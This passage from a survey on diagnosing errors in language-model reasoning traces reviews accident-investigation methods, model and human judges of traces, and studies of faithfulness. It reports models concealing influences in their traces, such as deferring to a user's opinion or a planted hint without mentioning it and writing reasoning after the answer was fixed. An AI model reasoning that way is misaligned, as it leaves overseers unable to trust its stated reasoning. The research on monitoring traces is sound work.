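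A second problem is that investigators tend to find what they look for. Leveson argues that investigators' model of how accidents happen affects which data they collect and which causes they identify. The model can filter out some factors or draw attention to ones they would have missed. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter analysed the drowning of six students and their teacher in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge using HFACS, STAMP and AcciMap (which maps causes across the levels of a system), and got significantly different results from the three methods. The results don't necessarily contradict each other, since two methods may describe different parts of one event, but an investigator who uses only one method can't tell what it left out.

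Seegers and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by controlling which models received the reporter's theory. In one case, a truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the reporter blamed the speed-limit control. A single model given this theory produced three explanations, all of which treated the stop as a braking problem. In a group of models, only one received the theory. Another, given only the symptoms, produced the correct explanation, which was that briefly exceeding the speed limit had switched off the truck's search for undrivable terrain. However, this explanation ranked third because the ranking favoured explanations that several models had produced.

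Discarding the theory would also have been a mistake, because in another case only the model that had seen it gave a fully correct explanation. Every model also had to list evidence against its own explanation or state that it had found none. An investigator of reasoning traces could borrow both rules by having one reader examine the suspected step while another works from the question and the trace alone, and by having each list evidence against their own explanation or state that they found none.

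Knowing the outcome creates hindsight bias, which makes a mistake look more obvious than it was. The MIT course advises investigators to assume that people were trying to do a good job and to ask why their actions made sense at the time. Saying what someone should have done does not explain what they did. A reader who knows that the ticket cost 80 will see at once that step 3 is wrong, but it is more useful to ask what in the question, the prompt and the first two steps made the model likely to write it. The same bias affects how people diagnose traces. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, judges faulted sound traces whose answers they wrongly thought were false.

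Factors can also overlap across the levels of HFACS, which Lv and colleagues warn may make coding less consistent. In the Comair accident, for example, having one controller do two jobs could count as poor supervision by the local facility or as an organisational failure to fund more staff.

The categories within a level can overlap too. Shappell and Wiegmann define a skill-based error as a failure in an action done with little conscious thought, and a decision error as a plan that is carried out as intended but doesn't suit the situation. Step 3 could be either, depending on whether the coder sees it as a habit of applying percentages to the nearest number or as a deliberate but unsuitable check.

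Ezell and colleagues acknowledge similar overlaps in their own framework and say investigators should put a factor wherever it best helps them find a remedy. That works well for repairing one system, but not for counting causes. If one coder attributes 40% of failures to the prompt and another attributes the same failures to training, you can't tell from their totals which to improve first.

It is unclear whether switching to CAST would solve the problem. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues point out that researchers know little about how reliably analysts apply systems methods. They tested CAST and two other methods and found no meaningful difference in how consistent analysts were with their own earlier work, but that result alone does not show whether the consistency was good. Their companion study of whether the methods give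 correct results, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, calls for more research before investigators use them with confidence.

### Where the analogy holds and fails

The analogy with accidents in safety-critical industries is strongest when a language model is part of a larger system. A wrong answer that reaches a user has usually involved a prompt, a model, some software and perhaps a human reader, any of which could have prevented or caught the error. The analogy is weaker for a benchmark question with no tools and no user, where there may be little to investigate beyond the model, the prompt and the grader.

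The biggest advantage over accident investigation is that investigators can rerun a model on the same problem. No one could repeat Flight 5191's taxi with better signs, but someone investigating the ticket trace can change one sentence of the prompt, run the model a thousand times and count the failures. Many runs are often necessary. For example, showing that a new prompt cuts the failure rate from 6% to 3% would typically take about 750 runs with each prompt.

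Such a test needs the same version of the model, the same settings and the same inputs, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep them. Testing also gets harder as investigators move from the prompt to the model's training. Changing a prompt is easy, but repeating a large model's training without one part of it may be far too expensive. Investigators may have to compare existing versions instead, and these often differ in several ways.

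The remedies also differ. The MIT course criticises the habit of suspending or retraining the person who made the mistake, because the next person will work under the same conditions. Retraining a model changes every copy, so it can correct a fault much more widely than retraining one person in aviation would. It can also spread a new fault just as widely, as the GPT-4o update did.

The work involved limits how often anyone can use the fuller methods. A pilot project at Google that Mylius cites took two engineers five months of part-time work, although it found defects behind at least four major incidents. That project used STPA, but a CAST investigation is also laborious because it has to cover many people and organisations. That much work makes little sense for one wrong answer to a price question, but it could be worthwhile for a serious incident or a group of failures that seem to share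 a cause.

Aircraft accident investigators can interview a pilot, but a model asked why it wrote step 3 produces new text that may have little to do with what happened. The trace is better evidence because the model wrote it before it answered, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect the reasoning behind the answer.

A flight recorder avoids this weakness because it measures the aircraft's speed and controls regardless of what the crew believed. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records for multi-agent systems, describes earlier calls for similar recorders in robots. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are logs made by other software, which can include the exact input, the tool results and the reason generation stopped. These logs can show that the model received a sale price of 60 and submitted 75, but not why it took a quarter of 60.

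## How well do judges find the error by reading?

Logs don't show why a model took a quarter of 60, so an investigator still has to read the trace or give it to a judge, a person or model that decides whether, where and how it goes wrong. Some safety researchers also propose using model judges for oversight, with one model reading another's reasoning and flagging problems. Yeadon and colleagues tested how well model judges assess traces, and how much it matters whether they know the right answer. The test used their 237 physics traces, of which 130 had no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step.

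### Eight judges, with and without the answer

The judges were eight models, from older open ones such as Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each reported whether a trace contained a false step and, if so, which false step came first. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces a judge flags and the share of sound traces it passes. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does flagging everything. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly everything, catching 97% of the faulty traces but passing only 8% of the sound ones, for a score of 0.525. When judges were not given the answer, Fable 5 scored highest, at 0.844, although the researchers had inadvertently consulted it on about three of the labels.

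The table gives averages over the judges.

| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Faulty traces where it named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Question and trace | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Also the reference answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Also the reference answer, described as correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Its own first verdict, then the correct answer | 0.783 | 41.8% |
| One step at a time, without the answer | 0.614 | 19.6% |

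Judges who knew the answer flagged more of the faulty traces, but were only slightly better at finding the error in the traces they flagged. They named the right step in about 45% of those traces, compared with about 42% for judges without the answer. Most of the rise from 26.1% to 37.9% across all faulty traces therefore came from flagging more of them. Some of the remaining misses may be disagreements over which step is wrong. On 19 traces where the physicists, the labelling models and the final label all agreed on the step, judges who knew the answer named it 63% of the time.

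A rule that flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the reference answer scores higher than every average in the table, even though it ignores the reasoning. It catches all 83 traces with wrong answers, misses the other 24 faulty traces and passes all 130 sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is (83/107 + 1)/2, or 0.888. A judge with the answer key can therefore score well without checking the reasoning.

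### Right answers with faulty steps

When Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges the correct answer, nearly all the improvement in detection came from traces with wrong answers. The share of these traces that the judges flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. Even weak judges did well, with Qwen3-32B flagging 96% and Fable 5 flagging 99%. On the 24 faulty traces with right answers, the share flagged changed by −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), which isn't evidence of improvement and doesn't establish a decline. The prompt had warned the judges that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

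The same difference appeared when judges gave a verdict before learning the answer. Once they learned it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty traces with right answers.

Most of the errors in the 24 traces were harmless. In one, a mistake in a number-theory formula put the same extra factor into two parts of the calculation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so multiplying it by itself gave 1 and the answer was still right. Of the two questions that a model got right by luck, one was the violin question. The other was to count the energy-like values of a certain kind below 14. The model treated every value except zero as part of an identical pair, and counted three. The supposed pair is two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three is correct.

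Errors that don't affect the final answer may be common in long traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that about 89% of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition mathematics were not used to reach the final answer. Among the errors examined to find out why, the model had most often switched to another strategy (40.0%) or checked and corrected the step (33.3%). A false step that a judge finds may therefore not be the reason the answer is wrong.

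Overlooking a harmless error doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answer. Yeadon and colleagues are concerned with oversight, where a model might reach an acceptable result by unacceptable means and a judge who relies on the result would miss the problem. Their 24 traces are limited evidence about that risk. Each trace accounts for about four percentage points of a judge's score, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16. The labellers knew the reference answers, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in traces with correct answers. The errors were also ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive a reader.

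### Swapping the answer

Traces with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they changed only the answer they showed the judge. They used seven of the eight judges.

In the first test, the researchers took 82 traces with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were known to be correct. For the ticket trace, this would mean telling them that 75 was correct. The judges flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer traces than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points fewer than when they had no answer. The strongest judges were just as vulnerable. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these traces when given no answer and 19% when given the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%.

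Judges even passed traces whose errors they could find. In 177 cases, a judge had named the exact step containing the error without being given the answer. The judge passed the trace in two of those cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

The second test used 50 sound traces, but the researchers certified a wrong answer, taken from another model's attempt at the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 (82.9%) were for a step in the middle of the reasoning, not the conclusion, although those steps were labelled sound. The reply form probably contributed. Judges who flagged a trace had to give the number of the first false step and a sentence naming the error, and they had no option to say that there must be an error but they couldn't find it.

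Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on a certified answer can be rational. In their collection, 107 of the 237 traces (45%) contained a false step, but only 24 of the 154 with right answers did (16%). A judge who trusts the answer key should therefore need stronger evidence before flagging a trace that agrees with it, and should assume that a trace that disagrees contains an error. This justifies being more or less suspicious of the whole trace, but not blaming a particular step, because the key doesn't show where the error is. The argument is also a weak excuse for passing the 98 traces, because a certified answer doesn't make a false equation true.

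### When the reader knows the answer is wrong

Someone diagnosing a failure is usually in the position of a judge with a certified answer, because a grader has already marked the trace wrong and the task is to find out why. But the answer key may be wrong, as it was for about one in six of the physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed. The person may well find an "error" even then, so a plausible diagnosis is no evidence that the key is right.

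Knowing the correct answer also affects which step judges flag. When they had it, the share of faulty traces that they flagged too late, at a step after the first false one, rose from 21% to 35%. They may have worked backwards from the conclusion and stopped at the first thing that looked wrong, though the experiment didn't test this. In the ticket trace, a judge who knows that the answer is 80 could easily object to step 4, where 75 first appears, and never question the 15 that step 4 uses.

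It is better for a judge to read the trace and write down a verdict and any step that looks wrong before seeing the answer. In the experiment, this order produced the highest share of correctly located errors (41.8%), though judges also raised more false alarms than when they had the answer from the start. An investigator can estimate how often a reader invents errors by slipping in a few sound traces with a false answer key. If the reader diagnoses those just as confidently, the diagnoses of real failures need more support, such as a test of whether repairing the step raises the success rate.

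### Errors that show up late

Even a reader who doesn't know the answer can flag a step later than the one that introduced the error, because a false step may look fine until a later one conflicts with it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. If a reader of the ticket trace misses the wrong base in step 3, the first obvious problem is step 5, which gives a price of 75 after step 2 gave 80.

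Their method, PRO, checks whether each step follows from what came before and fits the next step. In the ticket trace, step 2 passes the first test but fails the second, since an original price of 80 doesn't fit a discount of 15. This mismatch points to steps 2 and 3. PRO then has a model rewrite the suspected steps one at a time and checks whether the conflict disappears.

On grade-school mathematics traces that contained an error, PRO found the first false step 68% to 81% of the time, depending on which of four older open models it used. That was at most six points better than a method that only checks forwards. On medical traces with planted errors, PRO's rate was 27% to 42%, which was 8 to 15 points better than the forward-only method. But it also wrongly rejected sound traces at a rate 2 to 11 points higher, so some of the gain probably came from flagging more traces as wrong. The low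 medical scores suggest that a judge that does well on school mathematics may not do well elsewhere.

Hiding the later steps removes this kind of evidence, which may be one reason Yeadon and colleagues' judges did worst when they saw one step at a time. Another possible reason is that each step is a new chance for a false alarm. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps would flag 46% of sound 12-step traces.

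### False alarms that spread

One mistake by the judge can also lead to many more. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a checker that looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. It also records which steps depend on which. If the checker wrongly rejects an early step, it may also reject the later steps that depend on that one.

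One trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is a difference of two triangular numbers, which are the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6. But the web search returned a similar claim that wasn't equivalent, and the checker treated it as a refutation. This mistake caused false alarms on 18 steps in a row. Another run of false alarms in the same trace covered 98 steps.

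In a test on 13 long traces, the checker caught an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But on average only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, compared with 43% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues found that 44% of the checker's false alarms stemmed from earlier ones. A long run of flags may thus depend on a single judgement, so a reader should check the first flagged step, and the evidence against it, before rejecting the later steps.

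The opposite mistake is to accept a step because it follows from a false one. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a method called ARES to avoid this. It starts with the facts in the problem as its premises, and then works like this:

1. Take the next step and have a model estimate how likely it is to follow from the premises kept so far.
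2. Keep the step as a premise with that probability. Otherwise, drop it.
3. Continue to the end of the trace, then repeat the whole pass many times.
4. Score each step by its average estimate over all the passes.

Suppose the model gives step 3 of the ticket trace a 30% chance of following. ARES then keeps it in about 30% of passes. Step 4 needs the discount of 15, so it follows only in those passes and also scores about 30%. A judge that assumed step 3 was correct would have given step 4 a score of 100%.

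You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains of rules that link symbols such as "SG" and "C6". One chain used a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, then a real rule to get from SG to C6. When GPT-4o-mini judged the chain as a whole, it rejected the first step but accepted the second. With ARES, the same model rejected both. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept an F1 score of at least 89%, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

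ARES's advantage nearly disappeared on more natural traces. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.640 on the PRMBench benchmark, compared with 0.643 for judging the whole trace at once. On DeltaBench, a set of long traces, it scored 0.708, compared with 0.699 for a judge that treated all earlier steps as true. Errors in these traces cause later errors less often, and the labels don't always mark the steps that are wrong because of an earlier error.

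The "guarantees" in the title are also narrower than they sound. For a trace with *m* steps, ARES needs

*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

passes for all its scores to be within ε of their true averages with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10 steps and both ε and δ set to 0.1, that is 265 passes. But the "true average" is what the model would say over infinitely many passes, not whether the step is sound. If the model consistently misjudges a step, more passes only measure the misjudgement more precisely. ARES would not have prevented the false alarms about triangular numbers either. If its model had rejected the true statement, ARES would have dropped it, and the later steps would have lost their support.

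### The best model judges on hard problems

Some of the strongest results for judging individual steps come from mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), specialists spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Three leading models of 2025 wrote the solutions, so the errors occurred naturally. Of the 29 judges, GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps, 89.7% on whole solutions and 70.6% on finding the first error. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5 and may well do better.

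The scores for judging steps and for finding the first error differ partly because of how the specialists labelled the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so one error could make every later step count as wrong. A judge who notices the error two steps late misjudges two steps and may get all the others right, but still fails to identify the first error.

The researchers found that weak judges failed by marking nearly every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B's scores on first errors imply that it judged about 98% of one group of solutions correctly, either the sound or the flawed, and about 1% of the other. Given the tendency to accept steps, the 1% must be the flawed solutions. Success on easier problems was also a poor guide to performance. A specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test of finding the first error, but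 37.3 on this one.

Judges do worse on longer records, especially at finding the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested judges on the records of models that use tools. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points lower at judging single steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error.

### Human readers

People can find a plain mistake in a short trace. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 volunteers in university classes and showed them traces of about four steps on arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Some traces contained one planted error, such as a wrong calculation. When the trace was a plain series of steps, readers picked the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound traces.

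More elaborate layouts didn't help. Readers found the error only 57.1% of the time in traces that began with a plan, although this was the most popular layout, chosen as the favourite by 26% of people. In traces that split the problem into smaller questions, they found it 90.5% of the time but raised false alarms on 20.8% of sound traces. The samples are small because each person judged one trace in each layout. The 95.5% must be 21 readings out of 22, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% represent at most two and five readings respectively. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot in some layouts than in others.

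Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found much lower accuracy in *Critical or Compliant?*, a larger study with less clear-cut questions. Each of 800 online workers read one model's moral judgement about a pictured situation, along with its reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Omits an important premise or step | 39.4% |
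| Invents a detail | 66.3% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |

Omissions are hard to notice because there is no false sentence to point to. Six models that Park and colleagues tested on the same material had the same weakness, catching 30% to 68% of omissions compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a comparison of prompts, detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general request to look for errors to 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of error. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of sound traces. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Giving a judge a short list of failure types can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody needs the labels.

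Readers who agreed with a model's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. A matching answer had a similar effect on the model judges, but the result for human readers is only a correlation. Finding an error may have led them to disagree, rather than agreement making them less careful. Confident wording also led readers to report fewer errors. The researchers assigned tone at random, and readers reported errors in 47.0% of traces with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording such as "without doubt". These figures appear to include the sound traces, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms.

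Neither study used long traces, which people seem to find much harder. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to diagnose a long trace, and several complained that it was too long and repetitive or that they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises. Sixteen other people then tried the researchers' checker, which came with diagrams of how the steps depended on one another. Their traces included one with 97 steps. They gave the checker 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors, but the study didn't measure whether it helped them find more.

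## Which causes leave no mark in the text?

Even a judge who finds every false step in a trace may not learn what caused the wrong answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects what actually produced the answer. The ticket trace could be unfaithful in several ways:

- **It omits the cause.** The prompt mentions that a friend guessed 75, and this tips the model towards 75, but the trace never refers to the friend.
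- **It misstates the cause.** The trace presents the check in step 3 as the reason for choosing 75, but the model would have chosen 75 whatever the check had shown.
- **It follows the cause.** The model settled on 75 as it read the question and wrote the steps afterwards.

These can overlap, and all of them are compatible with the same five steps, word for word.

### Answers that depart from the trace

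A missing cause is easiest to notice when the trace supports one answer and the model gives another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a form of this that the company calls answer thrashing. In one training run, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but kept writing 48. It repeatedly wrote that 48 was a mistake, that it was typing 48 by accident, and at one point that a demon was responsible. In its final response it multiplied both sides by −2, got 24, and put 48 in the answer box.

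The correct answer is 24, but training used a wrong reference answer, so the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong reference answers. It concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its correct working. A reader can see the conflict in the trace but not its source, because the trace doesn't mention the reference answer.

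Anthropic found support for this explanation inside the model. It used an attribution graph, which maps how strongly different internal components contributed to an output. These components include features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning. The graph traced the answer 48 back to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model was processing the question. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to part of the question. The tool described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

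The bias towards 48 therefore seems to have existed before the model wrote any reasoning. This evidence comes from a single transcript, and an oracle's description is generated text that could be wrong. A more direct test would switch off the "48" feature and check whether the model then submits 24.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, suggests that the broader cause is memorised sequences, of which memorised answers are one kind. The newer model also thrashed on things that have no reference answer, such as variable names in code. Correcting the answer key would fix the triangle problem but not the thrashing on variable names, although the symptom is the same.

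Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. That is about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which suggests a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. The model usually recovers, but occasionally it submits an empty answer. Anthropic expects little thrashing in ordinary use. It also averaged the model's internal activity over 40 examples and found that representations of emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong word and fell back once the model recovered. This signal might help locate an episode, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the wrong word.

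When a trace contains no such struggle, asking the model for its answer again can still expose the mismatch. *TrAC* (2026) appends "The final answer is" to a finished trace and has the model complete it. In its example, the trace goes from x − 2 = 8 to x = 10, but the model submits 8. The second answer is 10, which reveals the error. The model's confidence might not have revealed it, because 8 appears in the trace as a valid intermediate result and the model may give it a high probability.

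This test would be less reliable for thrashing, since a model that strongly tends to write 48 could easily do so again. A model trained differently would be a safer reader.

### How often the reasoning and the answer disagree

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, measured mismatches between reasoning and answer in about 65,000 traces from six models. The questions were multiple-choice, mainly on history and government, in six languages. They translated the traces into English where necessary, removed the final answer and had a judge model choose the option that the remaining reasoning supported. They counted a mismatch when the judge's choice differed from the model's answer.

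| Model | English, all answers | English, wrong answers | Korean, all answers | Korean, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.9% | 3.4% | 8.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 2.2% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6% | 10.9% | 12.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 28.1% |

Only the first row is for a reasoning model. Its rates are the lowest, but the advantage nearly disappears for wrong answers in Korean.

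Mismatches were much more common among wrong answers. For Llama 4 Scout in English, the published figures imply a rate of about 1.4% among right answers and 10.9% among wrong ones. Slips after sound reasoning would produce such a gap, but the judge may also have contributed to it. The procedure gave judges the question as well as the trace, so a judge that could solve the question itself may sometimes have chosen the right answer regardless of the reasoning. That would create false mismatches only where the model's answer was wrong.

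The rates are rough for other reasons too. The judge chose the same option as the human annotators in only 15 of 24 test cases (62.5%), and some of the Korean mismatches may be translation errors. But if the figures are approximately right, most wrong answers match their traces. Checking for mismatches takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it will leave most failures unexplained.

The form of the answer also matters. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) examined transcripts from AI safety tests and found that no model had uniformly high or low rates of mismatch between reasoning and answer. On one test, a DeepSeek model had a rate of 17.0%, and two other models had lower rates. Some models seemed to shorten or abandon their reasoning when they had to answer briefly in a fixed format. The study also counts "perfunctory" reasoning, which doesn't contradict the answer but is too thin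 to have plausibly produced it. Perfunctory reasoning was the main problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the test where it had the most inconsistencies.

### What the trace leaves out

A trace can agree with its answer and still omit what determined that answer. Researchers usually study this by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) added misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or unauthorised information, to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open reasoning models. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

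| Reasoning mentions the hint | Visible answer mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Someone with access to the reasoning would have found no sign of the hint in about 12% of cases, compared with 67% for someone who saw only the visible answer, as users of many commercial models do. The hint went unmentioned in both the reasoning and the answer in 2.4% of cases when it was a professor's opinion, but in about 38% when it was a visual pattern.

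These figures could be too high or too low, because the word search misses paraphrases and counts ordinary uses of words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". Young reports that, in a companion study, the choice of method for classifying traces changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

The selection of cases also did not establish that the hint caused the answer. A model might have picked the same wrong option without the hint, in which case it had no influence to acknowledge. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* handles this better by recording separately whether an inserted bias makes a previously correct answer wrong and whether the trace refers to the bias.

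A trace can also omit what made an answer right. In an example from Richards et al., inserting a key fact changed a model's answer from wrong to right while its apparent reasoning stayed the same, so comparing the two traces would not explain the change.

### Failures without a stated reason

In ordinary failures, nobody has deliberately planted a cause, and sometimes the text contains no possible cause. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on emergencies in a simulated cockpit, such as an engine failure or an electrical fire. The models could read instruments and operate controls but had no access to the emergency checklists. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal in the aircraft's handbook and broke no safety rule. Each of 12 models attempted each of 73 tasks three times.

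The researchers then read all 557 failed runs by four models that reveal their reasoning. These runs contained 1,580 failed items, meaning unmet goals or broken safety rules. For each item, the researchers looked for a visible reason, such as a mistaken belief about the procedure.

| Model | Successful runs | Failed runs | Failed items with no visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 192 | 526 |
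| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 157 | 241 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 118 | 109 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 90 | 114 |

The number of failed items *with* a visible reason varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model. The weaker models therefore differed from the stronger ones mainly in how many of their failures had no visible reason. A reader could find a reason for at most a quarter of Qwen3.5-122B's failed items, but for at least half of Qwen3.7-Max's.

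In one failure, the reason for the error was visible in the text. While restoring power after an electrical fire, DeepSeek V4 Pro left a standby battery off, reasoning that the fire procedure had called for it to be off. The handbook requires something else, so anyone who reads the model's reasoning knows which belief to correct.

In the most common type of failure, which affected 54.4% of failed runs, the model skipped a step that it performed in another run of the same scenario, or replaced an acceptable setting with a wrong one, and gave no reason. Across all 12 models, Yuan and colleagues found that 44% to 89% of the steps a model skipped were ones it had performed in another run of the same task. The model could evidently perform those steps, so it probably didn't skip them for lack of knowledge.

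A trace that omits a step can still be faithful, because if the model never considered the step, there was no reasoning about it to leave out. But an investigator has to look beyond the trace for the cause, for example by finding where the run diverges from a successful one.

### Steps written after the answer was settled

Sometimes the text does contain reasons, but the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b partway through a trace. They compared these predictions with those of a model that read only the text.

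The probes could identify the final answer to easy questions that mainly require recall long before the text revealed it. The gap was smaller on hard science questions, where the researchers describe the reasoning as genuine. Stopping the model once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Many of the later steps on the easy questions therefore did little to determine the answer.

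*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) measured the influence of the written reasoning more directly, by replacing some of the internal activity through which the reasoning could affect the answer. The influence was close to zero on many question-answering items but reached 0.56 on some logic problems, on a scale where 1 means the answer depends entirely on the written reasoning.

Diagnosing a wrong answer depends as much on when the model reached it as on what the steps contain. If a probe could read 75 from the model's activity before step 1 of the ticket trace, the faulty check in step 3 might justify that answer rather than cause it. But the early reading might reflect only a first guess that the model could still have abandoned. Correcting step 3 and letting the model continue would help show whether that step caused the error.

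### Nine tasks where reading often fails

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces nine tasks for testing methods of analysing traces. Most involve predicting what a model will do next or determining whether something in the prompt influenced it. The correct answers come from running the model many times rather than from reading traces. Human reviewers and leading models prompted to act as judges often did no better than chance.

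In one task, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues had a model judge whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong. They ran the model 50 times on each post with a neutral question and 50 times with the user's opinion added. In one post, a man objected to people in relationships spending time alone with single people of the opposite sex. Given the neutral question, the model reasoned that he and his wife agreed about this, and concluded that he was not in the wrong. When the user suggested that he was, the model wrote about jealousy and outdated views and concluded that he was in the wrong, without ever giving the user's opinion as a reason.

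Each trace makes sense on its own. The user's influence is visible only when you compare the two sets of runs, but a judge has to detect it from a single trace.

Ivanova and colleagues compared model judges (GPT-5.2 with various prompts) with probes and with a classifier that used only the frequency of words in the trace. The score is the share of positive cases a method identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it identifies, so random guessing scores 0.25 and always giving the same answer scores 0. In another task, the prompt reported that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which was always correct, and the methods had to tell whether the model had deferred to the professor. Some of the results were:

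| Method | Similar questions | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Of these, only the attention probe, which can use internal activity from the whole trace, did not get worse on unfamiliar questions.

The largest gap was on the task of predicting whether a model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Classifiers that didn't rely on a language model did far better than the judges, and all the probes ranked the cases well even when trained on different kinds of problem. Some judges predicted that the model would stop in 97% to 100% of cases, but it stopped in only half. Part of their failure was therefore a bias towards one answer rather than an inability to tell the traces apart.

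Probes or word frequencies beat the model judges on six of the nine tasks. No method was best on every task. A model judge did best on some, and an agent with tools for examining the model's internal activity did best on others. When the researchers combined all the methods, using familiar data to choose among them, the combination beat people on six of the seven tasks where they compared the two.

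These results don't show how often reading fails in general, because the researchers chose tasks that were hard for a judge. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.2. A method can also succeed by detecting something other than the supposed cause. On the task about the user's opinion, measuring the model's uncertainty between answers worked about as well as the best methods. The model tended to be less certain where the opinion swayed it, so a probe could score well by detecting that uncertainty.

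### Diagnosis from the computation itself

A probe may detect that something went wrong without explaining it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to get closer to an explanation with the same kind of attribution graph that Anthropic used on the triangle problem. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that isn't trained for long reasoning. The method has four stages:

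1. Replace part of each layer of the model with a transcoder, a substitute that does approximately the same calculation using a small number of active features.
2. For each step that the model writes, build a graph showing how the input words and the active features influenced the output.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected.
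4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, each method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50. The other methods use the model's output probabilities or simpler measures of its internal activity.

| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier, trained on this task | Graph classifier, trained on another task |
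|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 92.47 | 55.11 to 69.59 |
| True/false logic | 58.81 | 75.87 | 45.77 to 61.58 |
| School mathematics | 62.55 | 70.17 | 44.37 to 57.04 |

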